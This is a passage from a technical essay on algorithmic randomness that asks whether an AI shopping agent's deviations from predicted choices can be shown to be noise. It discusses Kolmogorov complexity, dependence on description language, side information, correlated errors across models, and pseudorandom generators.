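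Batteries of statistical tests have the same limitation. A battery might count the ones, measure the gaps between them, and check for cycles or clusters. If the residual fails one of these tests badly, the failure yields a shorter description, which is evidence against the claim that the residual is noise. If it passes them all, it may still contain a pattern that none of them covers. The agent that deviates whenever the next digit of pi is an 8 would probably pass every test in an ordinary battery. Finzi and colleagues describe generators, widely believed to exist, whose output is computed from a short seed yet passes every test that runs in a reasonable time.

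Passing a test supports a much weaker claim than that the residual has no pattern. For example, an observer who has checked for cycles of every length up to 50 and found no strong ones can say only that the residual has no strong cycle of those lengths. Anyone can verify this from the string, and it may be all that someone predicting the agent's next purchase needs.

### Below the threshold

These results leave open whether the shopping agent's residual can be shown to have no pattern. The first theorem rules out a procedure that works for strings of every length. For residuals of exactly 1,000 bits, there is a program that contains a finite table listing every string with its complexity, though nobody knows how to fill in the table.

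Chaitin's theorem also leaves open whether set theory can prove that the residual has no short description. The theorem applies only to claims that a string's complexity exceeds L, which is estimated to be a few thousand bits or more, and the residual's complexity can't be much above 464 bits.

A proof that the residual's deficiency is at most 20 bits would be hard to find, because it requires ruling out every program shorter than 444 bits. About 4.5 × 10¹³³ bit strings could be such programs, and one would have to show that each prints something other than the residual or never halts.

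In principle, knowing a single number would be enough. Chaitin proved that anyone who knew how many programs of up to n bits eventually halt could work out the complexity of every string whose shortest program has at most n bits, and identify all the strings that need more. They would run all these programs until that many had halted, and would then know the rest never will. For programs of up to 444 bits, this number fits in 445 bits, less than half the length of the residual. But nobody knows the number, and Chaitin also showed that proofs of this kind are enormously long.

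Researchers have sorted all programs of a given size into those that halt and those that never do, but only for very small sizes. Much of this work concerns Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape while switching between a fixed number of internal states. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration that took two years to settle the five-state machines. It finished in July 2024 with a proof that any such machine that runs for more than 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape never halts. According to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), this meant settling 181,385,789 machines. General-purpose methods handled nearly all of them, but 13 needed individual proofs. A five-state machine takes only about 45 bits to write down as a table.

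BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* tracks the same problem for a different model of computation and measures program length directly in bits. It gives the largest possible output for programs of each length up to 41 bits, but only lower bounds for 42. The smallest known "cryptid", a program whose halting appears to depend on a hard unsolved problem in mathematics, is 74 bits long. Only finitely many terms of this sequence can ever be known, according to its entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

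The limit on what can be proved may also be below 464 bits. Some Turing machines halt only if set theory contradicts itself, so set theory, if it is consistent, can't prove that they run forever. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest machine known to be undecidable in set theory had 7,910 states in 2016 and 335 in October 2026. A table for a 335-state machine takes about 7,000 bits, but BusyBeaverWiki reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that 20 states are enough, which is about 250 bits. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (Aaronson, 2025), he wondered whether the number might be as low as 7, 8 or 9, for which the table takes fewer than 100 bits.

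If either guess is right, set theory can't settle whether certain programs much shorter than 464 bits halt. That would leave little reason to expect that anyone will ever prove the residual's complexity. It would not by itself make the complexity unprovable, because we can sometimes show that a program would print the wrong string even if it halted.

### When the source is known

We can be confident, without a proof, that a long run of coin tosses has no pattern. Shen (2011), in *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, considers tossing a coin n times and then asserting that the resulting string has complexity at least n − 1,000. The probability that this assertion is false is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If n is large enough, the assertion is also unprovable, but a scientist who refused to believe it would have to reject almost everything else that rests on statistics.

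Shen asks whether mathematicians could adopt such assertions as axioms, and finds that doing so would be safe but nearly useless. Suppose a theorem follows from the assumption that x is complex, for a large enough share of the strings x that the coin might produce. A counting argument proves that at least one of those strings is complex, so the theorem can be proved without tossing the coin. Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, add that these axioms might still make some proofs much shorter.

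The same reasoning can support a claim that deviations are noise. If each of the shopping agent's choices deviates independently with probability 0.1, the chance that the residual's deficiency exceeds 20 bits is below one in a million. An observer who knows that the deviations arise this way can be very confident that they have no pattern without testing the residual, but that confidence comes entirely from knowing the source.

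It is less clear that anyone has this knowledge about an AI system, even a language model. Software typically picks each word at random, but the model computes the probabilities, which depend on everything in the prompt.

Suppose two agents use the same software for the random draw. The first gives the more expensive product a probability of 0.1 in every pair. The second gives it a probability of 0.99 in 100 of the pairs and 0.001 in the other 900. Both deviate about 100 times in 1,000 choices. The argument from a known source works for the first agent. But where the second agent's deviations fall depends almost entirely on whatever feature of those 100 pairs swayed the model, and very little on the random draw.

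A developer who can read the model's probabilities can tell these agents apart directly. An outsider can present the same 1,000 pairs again and count how many produce a deviation both times. The count should be about 10 if the agent deviates with a probability of 0.1 on every pair, and about 98 for the second agent. Real shopping agents probably fall somewhere in between, since nudges on the page swayed some of o3's choices in the experiment by Cherep and colleagues.

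An observer can sometimes learn the source of the deviations, but only from the system's internals or from further experiments. Someone with only the behaviour record who assumes that the deviations arose by chance at a constant rate has already assumed that they are noise, which is what needed to be shown.

Vereshchagin and Shen allow that even our knowledge about coins could be revised, because later scientists may find regularities in the same records. They also recall that thousands of gamblers spent their lives and fortunes looking for the laws of roulette and other games of chance, and failed. Few residuals from AI systems have been studied nearly as much as roulette.

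## How the choice of description language changes the verdict

The length of a string's shortest program depends on the programming language. A rule such as "every tenth choice" might take 30 bits in one language and 200 in another, and the randomness deficiency changes by the same amount. The standard answer is the invariance theorem, which limits how much the shortest program's length can differ between two languages. For a record of 1,000 choices, however, the limit is so loose that it rules out almost no differences in length.

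### The invariance theorem

For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where K_A and K_B are the complexities in the two languages. The constant depends on the languages but not on x, however long x is.

To prove this, note that A can express any computation, so some program in A, of length t, translates programs from B and runs them. If we put this translator in front of B's shortest program for x, we get a program in A that prints x, so K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + t. A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with A and B exchanged, and c is the length of the longer translator. Shen compares the construction to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that comes with its own unpacking program.

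A version of this result is the "fundamental theorem" in Kolmogorov's *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968). But no language gives every string its shortest possible description. Shen explains that short descriptions are limited in number, so a language can shorten the descriptions of some strings only by taking short descriptions away from others.

### Two languages that disagree

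A translator between two full programming languages may be thousands of bits long. If c is 5,000, the theorem guarantees that the two complexities of the shopping agent's residual differ by at most 5,000 bits. This is no help, because the residual is only 1,000 bits long and has a program much shorter than 5,000 bits in any ordinary language, so the two complexities would differ by less than 5,000 bits anyway.

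Kolmogorov intended the theorem for quantities so large that the constant is negligible. He supposed that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so he thought the complexity of *War and Peace* was for practical purposes a single number. But a difference of a few hundred bits is large compared with 464 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that it is "not very meaningful" to say that one particular string has a particular complexity.

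Two real languages can disagree about the same residual. Suppose the agent takes the more expensive product on choices 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the first 100 prime numbers, the last of which is 541. PARI/GP, a language for number theory, has a built-in test for primes, and this program prints the residual:

`for(n=1,1000,print1(n<542&&isprime(n)))`

At 8 bits per character, including the one that ends the line, the PARI/GP program takes 320 bits. The noise model's code takes 464 bits, so the deficiency is at least 144 bits. Python, a general-purpose language, has no built-in test for primes, so a Python program has to include one. A compact program that does so takes 62 characters, or 496 bits. An expert might save a few characters, but probably not enough to get far below 464 bits. Someone working in Python might well conclude that the deviations are noise, while someone working in PARI/GP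 would conclude that they have a pattern.

More obvious patterns are still detectable when the language changes. If the deviations fall on every tenth choice, a program for the residual takes 184 bits in Python and 240 in PARI/GP, both far below 464.

### Rigged languages and grue

A description language can be designed to produce any desired disagreement. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, takes a string of a million coin tosses and defines a computer rigged to print it when the input is 0. If the input begins with 1, the computer drops the 1 and runs the rest as a program for an ordinary universal computer. The rigged computer is therefore also universal, since it can run any program the ordinary one can, with one extra bit of input. When the input bits are random, the ordinary computer prints the million-bit string with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), while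 the rigged computer prints it with a probability above one half.

The same construction works for the shopping agent. In a language where the program 0 prints the residual and every other program has a 1 added in front, the residual has a one-bit description. This makes it the simplest string in that language, simpler even than 1,000 zeros, however irregular the deviations are. Its deficiency is about 463 bits.

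A rigged description language can also hide a pattern. In one such language, a program either starts with 0 and gives the residual's position in the list of all 1,000-bit strings with 100 ones, or starts with 500 ones and continues as an ordinary program. This language is universal, but no string on the list has a program shorter than 464 bits, so deviations on every tenth choice count as having no pattern.

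The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about ordinary words in the mid-twentieth century. He defined "grue" so that it applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence so far therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two make different predictions about later emeralds. The mention of a date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

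We can invent a similar word, "cheapish", for the shopping agent. The cheapish product is the cheaper of the pair, except in the 100 choices where the agent deviated, where it is the more expensive one. The agent then picks the cheapish product every time. In a language where "cheapish" is a basic word, "cheaper" has to be defined with a list of exceptions.

### What rigging costs

The rigged language moves the 464 bits into its own definition. Running its programs on an ordinary computer requires a translator, which has to contain the residual. If the residual takes 464 bits in the ordinary language and 1 bit in the rigged one, the translator is at least 463 bits long.

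This counts heavily against "cheapish" but much less against "grue", because translating between "green" and "grue" requires only a date, which might take 20 bits to specify. Goodman's own answer was to prefer words that people have already used in successful predictions. This is close to requiring that the language be in use before the data arrive.

If the description language is fixed in advance and the noise model is correct, a large deficiency is very unlikely, whatever the language. This holds even for a language that gives very short names to a few strings, because the residual is very unlikely to be one of them. Giving the residual a one-bit name before the agent had made any choices would have required guessing it, with a one in 6.4 × 10¹³⁹ chance of being right.

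Someone who builds the rigged language afterwards is choosing from a family of 6.4 × 10¹³⁹ similar languages, one for each possible residual. It takes 464 bits to specify which one. Once we add those bits to the one-bit program, the deficiency is about zero.

Choosing among existing languages after seeing the data requires a much smaller correction. An observer can try 1,000 of them and report the shortest program found, if they add about 10 bits to specify its language. For the prime-numbered deviations, the PARI/GP program takes 320 bits, and one more bit specifies which of the two languages it uses, which leaves a deficiency of at least 143 bits. If the noise model were correct, the chance of a deficiency that large would be less than one in 10⁴³, so the Python user has to accept that there is a pattern.

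A pattern found in one well-known language therefore also counts as a pattern in the others, though its description may be slightly longer. Failing to find a pattern in one language doesn't show that users of another would fail too, because their language may have the missing concept built in.

### Longer records

The constant matters less as the record grows. With 100,000 choices and the same rate of deviation, the noise model's code takes about 46,900 bits. If every tenth choice deviates, the program is just a few bits longer than before, because only the number of choices in it has changed. Even in a language that needs a 5,000-bit translator to run this program, the deficiency is more than 41,000 bits.

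Weaker regularities take longer to show up. Suppose the agent deviates on 15 per cent of even-numbered choices and 5 per cent of odd-numbered ones. A code that uses this difference saves about 0.021 bits per choice, which is 21 bits over 1,000 choices and about 2,090 over 100,000. The saving passes 5,000 bits after about 240,000 choices. Soon after that, the pattern must show up in every language that needs a translator of 5,000 bits or less. But a regularity confined to the first 1,000 choices saves a fixed number of bits, so extending the record will never settle a disagreement about it.

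Each pair of languages has its own constant, and no single constant works for all pairs. For the residual of 100,000 choices, someone can again build a language that describes it in one bit and whose translator is about 46,900 bits long. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the question of which languages are reasonable a long-standing open problem.

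For infinite sequences, the choice of language doesn't change the verdict. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if some constant c limits how far any program can compress its initial segments. Changing the language changes the complexities of these segments by at most a fixed amount, so it can change the value of c but not whether such a c exists. *The random members of a Π⁰₁ class* (2016) gives the definition in terms of tests, without mentioning a particular machine, and all universal languages can express the same tests.

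Whether an infinite sequence counts as random doesn't depend on the description language, even if someone designs the language to change the verdict. A language has a finite definition, so its designer can build in the first million bits of a random infinite sequence but not the whole of it. Behaviour records are always finite, so this independence never applies to them directly.

### The search for a natural machine

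Even if we fix the language in advance, we still have to choose which one. Müller tried to settle the choice by comparing how easily universal machines can emulate one another. The rigged computer can emulate the ordinary one with only one extra bit, but the ordinary computer needs the whole million-bit string to emulate the rigged one. If unnatural machines are generally hard to emulate, a process that moves at random from machine to machine should rarely reach them.

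The process starts with any universal machine and gives it one random bit. After reading that bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, and that other machine receives the next bit. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the process takes that one. Müller hoped that in the long run the process would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine. Those shares could then serve as weights for averaging over all the machines, and the average would not depend on the choice of language.

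No such shares exist, as Müller shows by constructing an endless series of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ turns into an ordinary universal machine if the next i bits are all zeros, and into the next machine in the series otherwise. The chances of moving on are therefore 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and their product is about 0.289, so a process that starts at M₁ has at least a 28 per cent chance of following the series forever without ever returning. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, since each machine mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

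The process does settle down on some smaller collections of machines, but somebody has to choose the collection. Müller shows that no choice is uniquely natural, because relabelling the outputs of a collection that works gives another that works equally well. For example, we could change every machine so that it prints 1,000 zeros wherever it would have printed the shopping agent's residual, and vice versa. The machines emulate one another exactly as before, so their weights stay the same, but the residual and the string of zeros swap probabilities.

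Müller thinks every attempt to remove the constants will fail for this reason. The argument is convincing against any method based only on how machines emulate one another, since relabelling doesn't affect that. But people may have good reasons to prefer one language, such as what the strings describe or who will use the descriptions.

### How people judge randomness

People who look at a sequence and say that it seems random are also using a description language, though a very limited one. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003), in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, model such judgments as a comparison between two explanations of a sequence x:

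randomness(x) = log₂ P(x | random) − log₂ P(x | regular).

For a fair coin, P(x | random) is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of x. If P(x | regular) is 2^(−K(x)), the formula gives K(x) − n, which is the randomness deficiency with its sign reversed. But people miss some regularities that a program can express, such as the one in the digits of pi. Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore replaced the universal computer with weaker machines that recognise at most three kinds of regularity: repetition (including alternation), mirror symmetry and duplication.

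To test the models, they asked 40 students to judge whether each of 128 sequences of eight heads and tails came from a fair coin. Half the students saw each sequence all at once, and the other half saw one toss at a time, for 0.3 seconds each. For students who saw the whole sequence, the best model recognised all of these regularities, and its predictions correlated at 0.83 with the students' judgments. For those who saw one toss at a time, adding duplication improved the model, but adding symmetry did not improve it significantly. A symmetrical sequence such as THTHHTHT can therefore seem patterned when people see it whole and random when they see it one toss at a time. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that people recall items from working memory in the order they saw them, which makes a mirror image hard to notice.

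*Subjective randomness as statistical inference* (Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, 2018) compared these models with a measure based on the output of all Turing machines with five states and two symbols. That measure correlated with the students' judgments at 0.38 for whole sequences and 0.45 for one toss at a time, compared with 0.83 and 0.75 for the best of the weaker machines. The weaker machines still did better after a penalty for their additional adjustable parameters. Much of the Turing-machine measure's error came from sequences with symmetry or duplication, which people found less random than it predicted.

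The invariance theorem doesn't apply to these limited languages because they are not universal. For the digits of pi, the difference in description length between a language that can express only repetition and a universal one grows without limit as more digits are included. But a limited language covers only a few patterns, so each can have a short description, and a short sequence can then be enough evidence for a pattern. Griffiths and Tenenbaum make this point in defence of human judgment. It explains how people can find eight heads in a row suspicious even though a translator between programming languages is thousands of bits long.

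An observer who scans the shopping agent's residual and calls it noise has probably checked for little besides repetition, and would likely miss the primes. Observers can also see a pattern where there is none. Griffiths and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Falk and Konold in which 97 people rated sequences of 21 heads and tails. The sequences they found most random switched between heads and tails about 14 times, whereas a fair coin switches about 10 times on average. If 100 deviations fall at random among 1,000 choices, about ten pairs of them will be adjacent, and someone who expects more alternation might take those pairs for a pattern. Applying the result to the agent is an extrapolation, since the experiment used short sequences of coin tosses.

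### A defect or a fact about patterns

Grünwald and Vitányi describe complexity as an intrinsic property of an object, independent of the language used to describe it. This is reasonable for very long strings but overstated for a 1,000-bit residual, because the constant can be larger than the quantity it is supposed to correct. Kolmogorov was more cautious. He noted that fixing particular conventions would remove the constants, but doubted that anyone could do this without "explicit arbitrariness".

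For short records, then, the dependence on language limits precision. A saving of 10 bits may disappear when somebody rewrites the program in another language, but a saving of 280 bits, as with the Python program for every tenth choice, is convincing in any language that was in use before the data were recorded.

But much of this dependence on the description language seems to come from the nature of patterns rather than a fault in the measure. Whether "the first 100 primes" is a simple rule depends on whether one already has the concept of a prime number, and a measure that ignored this would leave out part of what makes a rule simple. This doesn't make patterns a matter of taste, because anyone can run the PARI/GP program, check that it prints the residual, and get the same count for the program's length.

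An observer can therefore make the modest claim that they found no short program for the 100 deviations in Python or PARI/GP, which others can try to refute. It is much harder to defend the claim that no short program exists in any reasonable language, because nobody has a list of the reasonable languages.

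## How side information and encoding change the verdict

Two observers who use the same description language can still disagree about a residual if one knows more about the choices. Vereshchagin and Shen admit that they oversimplify by starting with a bare string from an unknown device, because people usually know something about the experiment behind their data. Side information is anything the observer already has when describing the residual, such as prompts, product pages or the records of other agents.

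### The supplier names

The conditional complexity K(x|z) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives z as a free input. The randomness deficiency already uses this idea, with the noise model P as the free input. With side information z it becomes

d(x|P, z) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P, z).

A program can always ignore z, so extra information can raise the deficiency a lot but lower it by at most a small constant.

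Suppose that 50 suppliers sell the products in the shopping agent's 1,000 pairs, in no particular order. The agent takes the more expensive product exactly when it comes from one of five favoured suppliers, which happens in 100 pairs. An observer who sees only the choices and the predictions needs about 464 bits to describe the residual, so its deficiency is near zero. A second observer also has the supplier names. Picking five suppliers out of 50 takes about 21 bits. If the rest of the rule takes 39, a 60-bit program reproduces all 100 deviations, and the deficiency given the names is about 464 − 60 = 404 bits. (The 60 bits are an assumption about the description language, but a 200-bit rule would still leave 264.)

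Both observers are right. No short program prints the residual from nothing, and a short program does print it from the names.

The 404 bits measure the information that the residual and the names share, which Grünwald and Vitányi call algorithmic mutual information. They explain that it is symmetric up to a constant, so the residual must also carry information about the names. Each deviation narrows the supplier of the more expensive product from 50 candidates to five, and each conforming choice narrows it to 45. Over the whole record this saves 469 bits, or about 409 after subtracting the 60-bit rule. This differs slightly from 404 because the 464-bit code takes the number of deviations as known.

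Real agents respond to names like these. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers, and worked out which websites each model favoured. They looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the agents took the worse item 68 per cent of the time (the median across models and domains). With the sites the other way round, they took it 2 per cent of the time. To check whether the name mattered, the researchers swapped the displayed sites and left the titles and descriptions alone. In shopping, agents chose the same item 19 to 65 percentage points more often under the favoured name, depending on the model.

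These are tendencies rather than exact rules, so they leave weaker patterns. Suppose the shopping agent deviates on only half of the 100 pairs in which a favoured supplier sells the more expensive product, and on 50 of the other 900. Given the names, identifying the residual takes about 371 bits, describing the rule adds 60, and specifying the split between the two groups adds nearly 7. The deficiency falls to about 27 bits. That is still strong evidence, since chance would produce it less than once in 100 million records, but a longer description of the rule could eliminate the deficiency.

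### Longer records and oracles

A disagreement between two description languages matters less as the record grows, because a program of fixed length can translate between them. A disagreement about side information, however, grows with the record. With 100,000 choices and the same rate of deviation, the noise model's code takes about 46,900 bits. The program that uses the names is only a few bits longer than before, so the deficiency is about 46,800 bits given the names and still near zero without them. No translator can remove this difference, because every new pair comes with a new name that a fixed program does not contain.

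The same difference appears with infinite sequences, where the choice of language does not matter. An oracle is an infinite sequence that a program may consult while it runs. *Layerwise computability and image randomness* (2016) defines a sequence as random relative to an oracle if it passes every Martin-Löf test whose program may consult that oracle. An infinite version of the agent's residual could be Martin-Löf random for a deviation rate of 0.1 but fail a test that consults the supplier names.

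Van Lambalgen's theorem describes when two sequences of coin tosses, A and B, are random together. Chakraborty, Nandakumar and Shukla (2017), in *On Resource-bounded versions of the van Lambalgen theorem*, state that the sequence interleaving A and B is random exactly when A is random and B is random relative to A. It follows that if A and B are both random, A is random relative to B exactly when B is random relative to A, though they show that this symmetry can fail when computing time is limited. Because the theorem requires more than A and B each being random, examining two records separately is not enough to establish that they are random together.

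### Residuals that have a pattern only together

Suppose we have a 1,000-bit message and the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses, recorded as bits. The first string is the tosses. The second combines each toss with the corresponding bit of the message by exclusive or, which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

Both strings are almost certainly incompressible, even if the message is simple. For any message, every possible second string is equally likely, so it is no easier to compress than the tosses. But anyone who has both strings can combine them to recover the message. Describing the pair therefore takes about 1,000 bits plus the complexity of the message. If the message has a 300-bit description, the total is about 1,300 bits, compared with about 2,000 for two unrelated random strings.

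Cryptographers call this construction the one-time pad, and *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity and Quantum Key Distribution* (2008) analyses its security in terms of conditional complexity. If the two strings were the residuals of two AI systems that each depart from predicted behaviour half the time, an evaluator who tested each string separately would find no pattern, however long the testing continued.

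Checking every pair of residuals doesn't solve the problem either. If you combine two unrelated strings of 1,000 coin tosses by exclusive or to get a third, any two of the three look unrelated. But all three together take only 2,000 bits to describe, because any two determine the third. *On generating independent random strings* (2009) builds a much larger family from two random strings, in which every member is random and every pair is nearly independent.

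*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) distinguishes redundant information, which each of several sources has separately, from synergistic information, which is available only from the sources together. The two strings carry synergistic information about the message, while two copies of the shopping agent that deviate on the same 100 pairs carry redundant information about the supplier names. The full decomposition, which measures every kind of overlap, is intractable for six or more sources.

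Groups of language models can produce records of this joint kind. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents guess numbers meant to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. For each agent, Riedl recorded how far its guess departed from an equal share of the target. He found that two agents' departures together predicted their next ones better than the separate records did. Short records can inflate such estimates, so he compared the results with shuffled data and repeated the analysis with other estimators.

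Simple overlap between models' errors is probably the more common problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. Specifying one of three equally likely wrong answers takes 1.58 bits. If a second model agrees with the first 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise splits evenly between the other two options, specifying its answer takes only 1.37 bits given the first model's. Over 1,000 questions that both models get wrong, that saves about 214 bits, which can't be detected from either model's record alone.

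The overlap is larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

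Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because models tend to give a plausible wrong answer whether or not they are related. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models give the same wrong answer. In two of its four worked examples, the agreement is below that baseline. In those two cases, the question is side information that accounts for both models' errors.

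All these studies compare different models. Copies of one system have the same weights, so there is even more reason to expect their errors to coincide. Testing 20 copies one at a time and finding each residual patternless doesn't show whether they all deviate on the same purchases. Weak patterns can also add up. A deficiency of 5 bits in one copy is unremarkable, since chance produces one that large in at most one in 32 records. But if 20 copies that should be independent each have a 5-bit deficiency, the total is 100 bits, which chance would produce less than once in 10³⁰ trials.

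### What the string leaves out

To test a residual, someone must first encode behaviour as a string, which means deciding which events count as choices, which differences count as deviations and how finely to divide time. These decisions are not neutral. Grünwald and Vitányi note that binary code can represent observations in any alphabet in a "theory neutral" way, but this applies only to rewriting symbols that have already been recorded.

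Suppose the agent makes its 1,000 purchases over 100 hours. It loads a new price list at the start of each hour and uses old prices until the list has loaded. As a result, it buys the more expensive product on the first purchase of every hour, always within the first six minutes, and never at any other time.

One observer cuts the 100 hours into 1,000 six-minute slots and writes 1 for each slot that contains a deviation. The string has a 1 at every tenth place, so its deficiency is again about 434 bits. Another observer writes one symbol per purchase, as in the example so far. The gap between one deviation and the next is then the number of purchases in that hour, so if those numbers vary widely and without pattern, the string has no pattern either. There are about 6.4 × 10¹³⁸ ways to divide 1,000 purchases among 100 hours with at least one in each, and specifying one of them takes about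 461 bits, close to the noise model's 464.

The second result depends on how irregular the trade is. If it arrived independently at a steady average rate, most hours would have close to ten purchases, the gaps would be suspiciously even, and the description would be about 100 bits shorter.

An encoding that keeps all the information behaves like a change of description language, because a short program can convert the string back, but one that discards information can hide a pattern of any size. In this example, the string of purchases leaves out the clock times and the string of slots leaves out the conforming purchases, so neither can be recovered from the other.

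The definition of a deviation matters in the same way. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, GPT-4.1 failed about 9 per cent of the time to pick the one product that was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives, and it failed less often when the price gap was larger. If 90 of the shopping agent's 100 deviations cost the customer less than 1 per cent extra, an observer who ignores differences that small counts only ten deviations, and the noise model's code for the residual shrinks from 464 bits to 78.

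The verdict also depends on how long a stretch of data the observer examines. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, prove that structure an observer ignores reappears as apparent randomness. One of their examples is the Thue–Morse sequence, which is built by repeatedly replacing each 0 with 01 and each 1 with 10. Someone who counts single symbols finds as many zeros as ones and measures 1 bit of randomness per symbol, the same as for a fair coin. Someone who predicts each symbol from the previous one measures 0.92 bits, and someone who uses the previous two measures 0.67. The figure approaches zero as the stretches get longer.

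A choice of clock can also remove a pattern. Neuroscientists use clocks that run faster when a model expects more events. According to a theorem set out in *A common goodness-of-fit framework for neural population models*, the events look completely random on such a clock if the model is correct. Deviations that cluster in the evening would no longer cluster if the clock ran fast enough then. The pattern would now be in the definition of the clock, and an observer who reported the result without that definition would be hiding it.

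Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even whether a system has goals depends on such decisions. An observer has to choose the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, for example whether a random number generator is part of the agent. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That is too strong for encodings of residuals, because an encoding that keeps the clock times can reveal every pattern that the purchases alone reveal, and more.

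### Whether enough information makes everything patterned

In one sense, every residual has a pattern for someone who knows enough, because a very short program can print the residual when given a copy of it as side information. But that program would work equally well for any string, so we learn nothing about this residual from it.

Side information must therefore not contain the residual, even indirectly. A list of customers who asked for refunds because they had overpaid might identify all 100 deviations, but only because the deviations caused the requests. It is safer to admit only information that existed before the agent chose. If the noise model is correct, the deviations are independent of that information, and the earlier bound on large deficiencies still holds. A deficiency of 404 bits given the supplier names would then occur at most about once in 10¹²¹ records.

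Most side information that meets this condition reveals nothing. Short programs are just as scarce when every program receives the same extra input, so few strings become much easier to describe. *Spectral approach to the communication complexity of multi-party key agreement* (2023) notes that the vast majority of pairs of strings of equal length are independent. A large quantity doesn't help either. An enormous table of random bits would contain the residual somewhere, but the program would have to specify its position. A given string of 1,000 bits typically first appears after about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ places, so specifying its position takes about 1,000 bits, more than twice as many as it takes to describe the residual directly.

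An observer must also declare what they conditioned on, including what they tried without success. Searching 1,000 product attributes for the best fit requires subtracting about 10 bits from the deficiency, as does searching 1,000 languages. That is a small part of a deficiency of 404 bits but more than a third of the weaker one of 27. Someone who claims to have found no pattern must make the same declaration. An observer with the supplier names can check the claim "The deviations are noise, given prices and page positions." If the claim omits the prices and page positions, nobody can tell whether the names would refute it. A study that averages over prompts has already discarded information that might refute it.

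## How the observer's computing power changes the verdict

Two observers with the same description language and the same side information can still disagree about whether a residual is noise if one of them can run longer computations. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture this difference, because it measures a program's length, not its running time. A Martin-Löf test also has no limit on its running time. Real observers have limited computing time, and cryptographers have defined randomness for observers with such limits.

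### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. Let G be a function that stretches a k-bit seed s into n bits, let u be n coin tosses, and let D be a program that reads n bits and answers 1 or 0. In the standard definition, which Finzi and colleagues use, G is a pseudorandom generator if

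|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| < negl(k)

for every D that runs in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. The term negl(k) stands for a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every c. Cryptographers call two sources that meet this condition computationally indistinguishable. An equivalent condition is that no fast program, after reading the start of the output, can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

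Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be an example, since recovering the primes from the product appears to be very hard. Most of modern cryptography depends on the conjecture that one-way functions exist. Proving that conjecture would establish that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

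Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and the generator's program is 3,000 bits long. The program, the seed and the output length together describe the string in about 3,300 bits. Encoding the same string under a fair-coin model takes a million bits, so the randomness deficiency is about 996,700 bits.

An observer with unlimited time could discover this by trying all 2²⁵⁶ seeds. At most one in 2⁹⁹⁹⁷⁴⁴ million-bit strings is an output of the generator, so a test that rejects those outputs is a valid effective test in Martin-Löf's sense. But a computer that tried 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to finish.

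An observer with limited time can't shorten the string by much either. Fewer than one in a million strings of coin tosses can be shortened by more than 20 bits. If a fast compressor shortened the generator's output by that much far more often, checking for this saving would be a fast test that separates the output from coin tosses. The generator's definition rules out such a test. The shortest description this observer can find is therefore nearly a million bits long, although one of 3,300 bits exists.

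The definition concerns what happens as seeds grow longer, so it guarantees nothing about 256-bit seeds in particular. People trust a generator with seeds of that size because known attacks on it have failed.

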